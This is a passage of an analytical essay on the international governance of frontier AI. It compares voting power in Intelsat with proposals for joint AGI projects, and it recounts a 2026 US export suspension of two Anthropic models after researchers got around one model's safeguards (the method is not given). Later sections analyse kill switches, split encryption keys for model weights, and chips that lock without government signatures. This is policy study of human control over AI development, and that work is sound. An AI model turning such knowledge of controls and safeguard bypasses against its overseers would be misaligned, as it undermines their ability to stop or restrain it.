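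Their clearest gain was permission to set up regional systems. The United States had wanted a single global network, and the interim agreements did not allow rivals. The permanent agreements kept the language of a single system but included a procedure for separate ones. A state that wanted one had to consult Intelsat, whose Assembly would consider whether the new system would do significant economic harm to the common one, but could only make recommendations. The European organisation Eutelsat put its first satellite into orbit in 1983, and the Arab states did the same in 1985.

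The United States later used the same freedom. In 1984 President Reagan approved private American satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat, although many other members objected. Competition from these systems and from undersea cables eventually led to Intelsat's privatisation. By then the United States no longer needed a global system to compete with the Soviet Union for goodwill, and it had less reason to protect the body it had founded.

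### Symphonie and the European rocket

The right to own satellites was worth little to countries that could not launch them. In 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. They planned to use a European rocket, Europa II, but its only launch failed in 1971 and European governments cancelled the rocket in 1973. France and West Germany then turned to the United States, the only other realistic supplier of launches.

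The Americans agreed to launch the satellites on condition that France and Germany used them only for experiments, because commercial service would have competed with Intelsat. NASA launched the first in December 1974 and the second in August 1975. Both worked well and carried television and telephone tests between several continents, but France and Germany could not sell the service.

The United States could impose this condition because it owned the rockets, and it could have done so even with 10 per cent of the votes in Intelsat. The 1973 agreements had given the Europeans more formal influence over Intelsat and a procedure for setting up rival systems, but the Americans could still decide whether to launch any rival's satellites.

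European governments had been asking since around 1970 whether they could rely on American rockets to launch commercial satellites, and the United States attached conditions to its answers. In July 1973 they approved a French proposal for a new launcher, later called Ariane. France paid most of the cost. Ariane first flew in December 1979, and in 1983 it launched both Eutelsat's first satellite and one of Intelsat's. By the end of the 1980s it had about half the world market for commercial launches.

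French officials often cited Symphonie as proof that Europe needed its own rocket. It helped their case for Ariane, but France already had a rocket industry and also wanted independence in space for military and political reasons. The other governments accepted Ariane as part of a larger bargain in which West Germany got a laboratory for the American space shuttle and Britain got a satellite for communication with ships. Without Symphonie, France would probably still have wanted Ariane, but it might have found it harder to persuade the others to help pay.

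### Outside options and control of the equipment

The Soviet Union in 1946 and the Western Europeans in 1964 both faced a technological leader that could outvote them or block what they wanted. The Soviet Union refused to join because it could build a bomb itself, which it did in three years, while the Europeans joined because they could not yet build a satellite system. Joining would also have made it harder for the Soviet Union to act alone, by exposing secret mines and stopping the bomb programme. European firms, however, gained knowledge from Intelsat that later helped them work without it.

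The two cases also differed in what the leader needed from other states. A global satellite network needed ground stations abroad and radio frequencies, which an international conference allocated with one vote for each state. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it still had to win some consent for the network. In 1946 it could keep its bombs without Soviet help, but it wanted the Soviet Union not to build any, and Stalin was unwilling to agree to that.

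These two cases cannot show how much outside options alone affected the outcome, because the risks were so different. A member of Intelsat might lose money or contracts after a bad vote, but it could withdraw, whereas a mistake about atomic weapons might leave a country defenceless. Even with an equally good alternative, a government would probably have demanded much stronger guarantees before giving up a bomb than before sharing a satellite.

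Control of the equipment had a more direct effect. Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process, so the Americans could have stopped at any point before then. Intelsat's members owned the satellites jointly from the start, and their votes on how to use them mattered, but the rockets remained American. Changing the voting rule could not let the Europeans launch a commercial satellite without American permission, and they had to wait until Ariane flew.

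## Who can decide about frontier AI today

The United States could keep European satellites out of commercial service because it owned the rockets. It has similar power over frontier AI because the companies that develop the most capable models outside China are American and must obey American law. China regulates its own developers. Nearly every other state depends on foreign companies for the best models, although a few supply machines and chips that the United States and China need.

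### Where the compute is

Companies train frontier models on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, so compute is a rough guide to which countries could develop one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15 per cent. Clemens Fuest, who heads Germany's ifo Institute, gave the same shares for both countries in June 2026 and put Europe's below 5 per cent, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

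Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) gives a newer estimate based on customs records. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18 per cent elsewhere. The two estimates count different things, so the lower Chinese figure doesn't show that China is falling behind. Smuggling also makes China's total uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate would be about a third of China's compute.

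Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Some of this compute is outside the United States. If Microsoft runs a data centre in Norway, the Norwegian government decides about land and electricity, but the US government can still give orders to Microsoft.

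Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* predicts that European computing capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031, assuming that companies and governments complete most of the projects they have announced. But a country needs more than chips to build a frontier model. France has Mistral, the closest the EU has to a frontier developer, and most member states have no comparable company.

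### What other countries supply

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that these chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

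These suppliers give their governments influence that no treaty provides. In 2023, for example, Washington needed Dutch and Japanese help to restrict China's chip industry. Governments can use this influence much more easily alongside the United States than against it. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a legal basis for controlling their sale. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection. If the Netherlands stopped exporting the machines to pressure Washington, it would hurt TSMC first.

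Such a ban would also work slowly. The chips already in American data centres would keep running, so a shortage of new ones might take a year or more to matter, though the shortage would come sooner if ASML also stopped servicing the machines it had sold. By contrast, the United States can cut off access to a model within hours, as it did in June 2026.

### How Anthropic came to withdraw two models

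On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

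The government banned only foreign access to the two models, but Anthropic complied by disabling both for everyone, Americans included. The press reports of a withdrawal were therefore right. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect at once and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses. The company has an interest in saying so, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control agency, told Congress that the government had assessed the risk itself. Officials had already asked Anthropic to hold the models back but failed to persuade it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

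The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes what it calls the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department imposed the controls through a type of letter that tells a single company it now needs a licence. Kessler testified that such a letter does not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). If the State Department had no formal right to object, then allied governments had none either.

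The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had built a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised the US government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and compute for testing. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls and mentioned a promise to work with the government on releases of "future models".

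The United States therefore ended up with more influence over Anthropic's releases than it had in May, and other developers could see that the same might happen to them. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

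### What allied governments could do about it

Britain was as well placed as any foreign government to seek an exemption, since its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The order made no exception for British users, so the prime minister's office asked Washington for one. DW reported that the Americans rejected the request. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) adds that they told Britain there was "zero chance", but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* traces those words to one unnamed source in the Telegraph. City AM also reports that officials preferred to lift the ban for all countries at once.

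The ban also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, as Chatham House pointed out in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Days before the ban, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with the EU's cybersecurity agency. The EU then had to raise the matter with the White House, because Anthropic could not lawfully supply the model.

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, was meeting in France that week. President Macron led talks on giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). A source told Reuters that these partners could be countries or companies, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. Macron warned that Europeans would not buy models that someone could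 switch off overnight. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access.

It is hard to tell whether any of this helped. The allies got Fable 5 back on the same day as everyone else, and American organisations got Mythos 5 before foreign ones. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners. Allied complaints may have hurried the decision, but so may the new filter or an open letter in which more than 170 technology executives criticised the ban. Britain would score well on a measure of bargaining success, since it wanted access and had it by July, but most of that score may be luck.

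Governments did have substitutes. They could use Anthropic's older models or those of other American companies, although Washington could restrict these in the same way. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A government that has downloaded the weights can run the model on its own computers, and nobody can take it away. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was among those that could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Models with published weights usually trail the best American ones, so they only partly make up for a ban.

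The shutdown strengthened calls for Europe to build its own models. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes how these calls were taken up by Geert Wilders in the Netherlands and by French politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella. European governments responded similarly to the Symphonie conditions by building their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew more than six years after they approved it.

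### How supervision in the EU passed to the Commission

The EU is the only group of states that has adopted binding rules for frontier models by majority vote and enforces them jointly. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act left most enforcement to national authorities and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT was released the following year. The final law, which entered into force in August 2024, gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of companies that provide these models, and its AI Office carries out this work. National authorities still supervise most of the products that other firms build on the models.

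The members thus pooled control when they adopted the law and delegated it when they handed enforcement to the Commission. They had already tried relying on national authorities to enforce the EU's data protection law. Under that law, the authority of the country where a company has its European headquarters takes the lead, and many American technology firms have theirs in Ireland. This gave the Irish authority far more influence than Ireland's size would suggest, and other authorities often complained that it was slow. No member has a comparable position over frontier models.

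The companies' duties began in August 2025. They must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. They have further duties for models with "systemic risk", such as testing for serious dangers and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model and require a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. DW put Anthropic's revenue in June 2026 at nearly $47 billion a year. The maximum fine at that rate would be about $1.4 billion, but Anthropic's turnover in the previous year was much lower.

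The members kept a say in some of these decisions, but none has a veto.

| Decision | Who takes it | How member states can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Commission, after consulting the AI Board | They can't, unless a court annuls the decision |
| Fining a company or restricting a model | Commission | As above |
| Changing the compute threshold for systemic risk | Commission | A qualified majority in the Council objects |
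| Detailed rules on how the Commission tests and fines | Commission, with a committee of member states | A qualified majority in the committee opposes them |
| Amending the AI Act | Council and Parliament, on a Commission proposal | A blocking minority in the Council |

The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, advises the Commission and helps national authorities coordinate, but it can't block a decision about a model. The committee that votes on the detailed rules has more power, but governments need many more votes to stop the Commission there than to stop a new law. France, Germany, Italy and Malta have enough people to block an amendment to the AI Act. To block the Commission's detailed rules for good, they would need at least eleven more governments, and the whole group would have to represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A simple majority can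 send the rules to an appeal committee, but the Commission can go ahead if that committee fails to reach a qualified majority either way. Russia and China faced the same problem at the UN, where sanctions on Iran came back because the Security Council had to vote to stop them and didn't.

It is too early to judge the new powers by the fines. Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let it reply. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and took almost two years to impose a fine. Companies also have until August 2027 to make frontier models they released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

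The prospect of enforcement had some effect before the Commission could fine anyone. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, though the Act still binds both. We can't tell how much the code changed what the signatories do, because several of them already had similar safety policies.

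### What France, Germany and Italy got in 2023

Governments' influence over these rules was greatest while they were negotiating the law. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on all "foundation models", the term then in use. France, Germany and Italy objected that autumn. The French and German governments hoped that their countries' young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would compete with American ones. The Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting on 10 November after the three countries pressed for no binding rules on the models at all.

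Later that month the three governments proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about their models, with no sanctions at first. The three had about 47 per cent of the EU's population, more than enough to meet the population requirement for a blocking minority, but they still needed a fourth member state to form one.

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December, under a Spanish chair. The three governments lost on the main question, since the deal included the binding rules and fines they had opposed, but they gained much on the details. Most models were subject to only light duties, and in 2023 very few had used enough compute to fall under the stricter ones. Developers could rely on a code of practice to show compliance, and those who published their models openly were exempt from some of the paperwork.

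Macron complained a few days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. France held out for several weeks, but Germany and Italy accepted the text, which left France too few partners to block it. The ambassadors of all 27 members approved it on 2 February 2024, so France's failure to block it would not appear in a count of lost votes.

This fits the general finding that large states do no better than small ones in EU lawmaking, but one negotiation is weak evidence. It is also unclear how much of the leniency the three governments caused. Spain and some members of the Parliament were already trying to limit the heaviest duties to a few models, and the companies were lobbying everyone.

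### Bodies that bind nobody

Outside the EU, states can discuss frontier AI in several bodies, but decisions made there have an effect only if governments or companies choose to act on them. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first two meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence without telling governments what to do.

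In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States lost almost nothing by this defeat, because the panel can't inspect American companies or require them to answer questions. Small states have equal votes in the Assembly partly because those votes aren't binding.

The network of national AI institutes is smaller and more technical. Nine countries and the EU founded it in 2024 to share methods for testing models. The founders included the United States and Britain, but not China. Kenya and Singapore work in it alongside the United States, whose firms build the models. An institute's work depends on what companies let it see, and its government may have no power to act on the results. Britain's institute could help improve Fable 5's safeguards, but that gave Britain no say over who could use the model.

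The United States and China have started a dialogue on AI that excludes everyone else. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi planned to take the dialogue further at a regional summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The day before the summit, neither government had announced who would run the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

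Each side in this dialogue has a veto. Neither has promised to slow down or limit any model, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. If the two sides did agree on limits, they could implement most of them without anyone else's vote. Other governments would have to influence them before they agreed, through an ally or through what those governments supply.

### What a veto is worth without a developer

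A state with no frontier developer still controls its own market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Italy had no comparable model of its own, and it got these changes without a vote in any international body.

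Such a threat works if the company would lose more by leaving the market than by complying. Suppose a company makes €100 million a year in profit in one country and €3 billion in the whole EU, and the safeguards a regulator wants would cost it €500 million a year. It would leave the single country but stay in the EU. This is the best argument for pooling in the case of AI, since Malta or Estonia could hardly obtain such safeguards alone. It also suggests that the members gave up little by handing enforcement to the Commission, because few of them could have used the power effectively on their own.

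A regulator can keep a model out of its market, but it can't make a company offer one or stop the company's own government from forbidding the sale. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next image-processing models in the EU, and blamed unclear rules. If the Commission had already had its full powers in June 2026, those powers would not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner.

As with any veto, the value of this power depends on the default outcome, which here is no sale. The veto is valuable to a government that mainly wants to keep a dangerous product away from its citizens, but of little use to one that fears its hospitals, firms and cyber defenders will go without the best models.

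The threat to close a market also becomes less credible as models become more useful. Italians could manage without ChatGPT for a month in 2023. If banks and power companies come to rely on frontier models to find security weaknesses before attackers do, a regulator will hesitate to order one off the market, and the company will know it. The risk that the US government could answer a large fine with tariffs can also weaken the threat.

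Some dangers don't depend on where a company sells its model. The EU could refuse to let Mythos 5 into Europe, but a criminal who stole a copy or got around its safeguards elsewhere could still use it against a European bank. To reduce that risk, European governments would need some say over how the company tests and guards the model before anyone uses it. The Commission can make such demands of any company that wants to sell in the EU, but a company that keeps its best model for its own use, or sells it only to Americans, has much less reason to comply.

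## Proposals for joint control of frontier AI and what their voting rules would give each state

A foreign government could get a say in how a company tests and guards its best model by becoming a part-owner of the project that builds it. The philosopher William MacAskill describes such a project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill based the plan on Intelsat and calls it "Intelsat for AGI".

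The founders would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four with essential chip industries (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). Members would need the project's approval for any training run of their own above 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build its models.

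### Who could carry a decision and who could block one

A member's votes would match its share of the ownership.

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other countries and companies that buy shares | 23% |

Countries in good standing are those that haven't trained large models without permission or attacked a member.

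Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would always have, so no other member's vote could change the result. On these decisions, every other member would have a voting power index of zero, as Luxembourg did in 1958. MacAskill intends this, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that other countries would have real influence over only a small number of decisions, while the United States would run the project day to day.

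Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States would have a veto, because all the other members together would hold only 48 per cent of the votes. Any four of the other founders could also block a decision, because only five founders would be left to support it. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could therefore block a decision together, as could the four chip-making founders, so the United States would need the support of at least one country from each group.

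The founders' test treats New Zealand and Germany alike. If a major decision needed only the United States, which holds a veto, and any five of the other eight founders, the Shapley–Shubik index would give the United States 44 per cent of the voting power and each other founder 7 per cent. The index assumes that the nine founders join the yes side in random order, and the American vote is decisive if it comes sixth or later, which happens four times in nine. Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip but would not be a founder, because MacAskill hopes that leaving it out will make China more willing to join.

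The two-thirds majority of votes is a separate requirement. The nine founders together have 67 per cent, just enough to meet it. If the eight smaller founders have equal shares, the United States and five of them have 61.4 per cent and need another 5.3 percentage points from countries that joined later.

The other members' influence depends largely on which decisions count as major. The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's plan lists the choice of company, limits on how the AI may behave, the release of models, enforcement and changes to the treaty itself. The list does not include starting or pausing a training run, or approving a run outside the project. As drafted, the treaty would let the United States approve an American company's run and refuse a Dutch company's, whatever the other members thought. The allies could try to settle some of these matters in advance through the project's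 safety policy, which needs two-thirds of the votes.

### Shares that carry no votes

The draft treaty also leaves out the founders' test, so the American allies lose their right to block major decisions. Such decisions require only two-thirds of the "vote share", and the United States could get the 14.7 points it lacks from new investors, without the support of any other founder. China, which the plan invites to join, could buy that many points, and the two countries could then rewrite the treaty over the objections of all eight allies. MacAskill may have forgotten to include the test in a plain-English draft.

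Companies can buy shares but get no votes, which also affects how much voting power each state has. The 10 per cent for countries in good standing might not carry votes either, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many of those countries would not be members.

| Shares that carry votes | American share of votes | Extra points needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
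| All | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | None |

The United States would hold two-thirds of the votes by itself if 22% of the ownership carried no votes. This would happen if companies bought nearly all the shares for sale. It would also be the case on the first day, before anyone had bought them, when the project would choose its company and set the first limits on its AI. The United States could make those decisions alone under the draft treaty, but would need the support of five other founders under the summary's rule.

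The drafters could reverse the effect by requiring two-thirds of all shares, including those without votes. The companies' shares would then work like votes against. Voting members would hold only 77 points and a decision would need 66.7, so the eight smaller founders could block it with their 15 points.

### Kill switches and divided keys

The allies' votes would be useless if the United States ignored them, so Forethought's plan would put half of the project's computing capacity in founding countries other than the United States. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. MacAskill wants these switches in case the United States takes full control of the data centres once the project has built AGI.

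It isn't clear how many leaders would have to agree to use a shutdown switch. If one is enough, New Zealand alone could shut down the project, which is far more power than its votes would give it. If all nine must agree, the United States could veto a shutdown, so the switch would not restrain it. If six must agree, the United States and any three allies could keep the project running.

MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse. A note in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares of half the chips, any four of them acting together could destroy a quarter of the total. That would set the project back, but might not stop it for long. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*,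 estimate that the cost of the leading computing clusters has been growing 1.9-fold a year. At that pace, losing even half of the hardware would undo about one year's growth in spending.

The other safeguard applies to the model's weights. The project would encrypt them, if this proves technically feasible, and nobody could unlock them without the agreement of six founders. MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. To let any two of nine governments recover a key, draw a straight line that meets the vertical axis at the key's value, and give each government a different point on the line. A single point fits any number of lines and reveals nothing, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. To require six governments, use a curve with five random coefficients, where s is the key:

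f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Any six points determine this curve, and five reveal nothing about s.

This key-sharing rule would give the United States less power than the voting rule does. With only one of the nine pieces of the key, it would have no veto, and six of its allies could unlock the weights without it. The American government would probably ask for extra pieces or a second lock of its own.

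Dividing the key would also protect only the stored copies of a model's weights, unless the chips can hide the weights from the people who operate them. The weights must be decrypted while the model runs, and half of the computers would be in the United States.

An ally's vote has no influence on ordinary decisions, so a switch that one government can use alone gives the ally more influence than its vote does. But the switch can only stop the project, and the other governments know that an ally is unlikely to destroy its own stake in AGI because it dislikes the budget. The switches are useful mainly against an outright seizure, which the 1946 plan to spread atomic plants among countries was also meant to guard against. The founders' test is more useful to the allies for decisions about how the AI behaves or when to release it.

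### Allies without votes

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, doubts that the United States would share even this much. Belfield also proposes a joint project of the United States, its allies and the main companies. The project could decide by consensus, by one vote per state or by votes weighted like the IMF's, but under any of these rules it might reach no decision or the United States might be outvoted. Belfield thinks the US government would more likely decide by itself, after informing or consulting the others.

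The closest comparison in Belfield's paper is the American-led programme to build the F-35 fighter. It has three tiers of partners, and a country's tier reflects how much it pays, how much technology it receives and how early it gets its aircraft. Belfield would also put the AI project's data centres in the United States, with American agencies in charge of security. Under this arrangement, the allies would have no votes and no means of switching off the data centres.

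The allies' influence would come from being able to build a rival project instead. Belfield imagines one with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and electricity from France, Canada and Scandinavia. But Belfield admits that this threat is not very credible, because Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. The threat would also weaken over time, because an ally that supplies a vital machine has the most influence before the data centres are full.

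Belfield's International AI Agency would set safety standards, inspect data centres and help spread the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA does for atomic energy. Countries that failed to meet its standards could not import advanced chips. If the agency copied the IAEA's equal votes, a small state could help write the standards, but enforcing them would depend on the few governments that can withhold chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each product covered by nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A majority of the agency's members could declare that the United States had broken the rules, but could not cut it off from chips that American companies design.

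### Buying shares in an American company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that investors everywhere, including foreign governments, buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. His model would not create a new international body. He suggests that a single country might own up to 20 per cent of a company.

Owning shares would not necessarily bring influence. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1 per cent of a company's shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes. A government with a fifth of all the shares, all of them one-vote shares, would have less than 2 per cent. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration and would like the votes to be widely spread. A reader commenting on *Open Global Investment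 as a Governance Model for AGI* argued that spreading the votes would require diluting or redistributing the shares of today's owners.

The host government would have more power than any shareholder. It could stop the company from releasing a product or developing better models. American law also lets the government limit foreign ownership of sensitive companies and restrict foreign investors' votes. Other governments could regulate what the company sells in their markets and, as a last resort, seize any of its data centres on their territory.

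Votes would matter even less if several companies competed, as they roughly do now. If shareholders persuaded one company not to sell something dangerous, another could sell it instead. Bostrom notes that anyone who wants the leading developer to have a large say over how AGI affects the world therefore has a reason to prefer one company, or very few. Having fewer companies would also give the votes in each more influence.

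### A project without the United States or China

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing capacity but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. The United States and China would not be members.

The proposal for a partnership does not include a voting rule. It calls for quick decisions without long searches for consensus, with member states overseeing a leadership that runs the daily work. The members would therefore delegate a good deal of control as well as pool it. Each government would have to worry about managers pursuing their own aims, as well as about the other governments.

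A state's vote would count for more in a body of nine equal members than in MacAskill's plan, where one owner would hold 52 per cent of the project. If the nine decided by simple majority, each member's vote would settle the result in 27 per cent of all possible combinations of votes, while an ally's vote in MacAskill's plan would never settle an ordinary decision.

However, the members might be voting on a weaker model. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing clusters equal to about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with more than a million in the United States. The EU plans five sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and the partnership could also try research methods that need less computing. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and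 China, but that figure includes many who now work for American companies and may not want to leave.

Most of the partnership's chips would be American too, and the proposal assumes that the United States would keep selling them. The American government could refuse or attach conditions, as it did to the launch of the Symphonie satellites. The partnership would give its members control over their own models, but freeing them from American suppliers would take much longer.

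### Chips that need approval from k of n states

Another group of proposals would build the voting rule into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a secure processor that checks what the chip does. The processor could, for example, block the training of a large model that had not passed certain safety tests. The chip would accept new rules only if enough governments had signed them with their cryptographic keys.

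If a new rule needs k of n votes, a state can block it alone only if it has at least n − k + 1. Aarne and Petrie write n − k, which is one too few. With nine votes and a threshold of six, a state needs four to block a rule. Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to insist on a blocking share, because the others could otherwise write rules that slow down the kind of chip or model it uses most. Their basic design therefore gives a veto to each member of a small group of major states or blocs. Smaller countries could share one signature.

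A vote would be harder to ignore if it were enforced through chips that stop working, wherever they are, without the required signatures. In an ordinary organisation, a government that loses a vote can refuse to carry out the decision, as Hungary did over asylum seekers. Belfield discusses a similar system, in which a large training run would start only after every party had approved it, and compares this to handing out vetoes.

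The protection depends on tamper-proof chips, and on every state being sure that nobody has tampered with them. Aarne and Petrie think that governments could build such a system, but existing commercial chips are probably not secure enough. A state that secretly broke the locks on its own chips could veto every new rule while its rivals still had to obey the old ones.

### Permission to train and orders to halt

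How much caution a veto adds depends on the default outcome. If nobody may train a model without permission, each veto is a brake on development. If training continues until the members order a halt, each veto protects the developer. With nine states, the number that must object in order to stop a training run is:

| Votes the rule requires | If training needs permission | If training continues unless halted |
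|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |

Under simple majority, requiring a vote to permit frontier AI development is equivalent to requiring a vote to halt it. The two rules are furthest apart under unanimity. A cautious state should want every member to be able to veto permission, while a state whose companies lead in AI should want every member to be able to veto a halt.

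"Intelsat for AGI" would let both the United States and its allies block major decisions, which include releasing a model and enforcing the rules. Four allies could block a release, and the United States could block any penalty for its own violations, much as the permanent members of the Security Council can. For limits on how the AI may behave, the effect of the voting rule depends on whether the project can train a model before members agree on them. MacAskill wants these limits to prevent the AI from being loyal to a single country. If training requires agreed limits, the allies can withhold their agreement until this one is included. If training can proceed without any limits, the United States can veto this one and go ahead.

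Aarne and Petrie change the default on a schedule by letting rules expire. A set of rules might last three months, and the chips lock if the governments have not signed new ones by then. Three governments might, for example, be willing to allow unsupervised training up to 10²⁶, 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ operations respectively. If the old, permissive rules stay in force until all three agree on a change, the most relaxed government can hold out for 10²⁸. If the chips will lock next week, the most cautious one can hold out for 10²⁶, provided that going without them would hurt it less than the others.

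Locking every chip would be a disaster for anyone who relied on AI, so Aarne and Petrie would let some of the governments extend the old rules. It is hard to decide how many must sign. If one signature is enough, a single state can keep lax rules in force, perhaps secretly and only in its own data centres. If two of three must sign, any two can refuse until the third makes concessions.

A better solution would let locked chips keep running a basic set of permitted uses. Hospitals and banks could go on running approved models while research on new ones stopped, which would make locking the chips a realistic option for governments. Aarne and Petrie think this would be very hard to build at first, and they doubt that major states would accept a rule that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely.

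### Delay

Bostrom argues that AI may develop too fast for ordinary regulation, and that many decisions will need executives who can act immediately. This objection applies especially to a rule that requires permission before acting, because any late answer has the same effect as a refusal.

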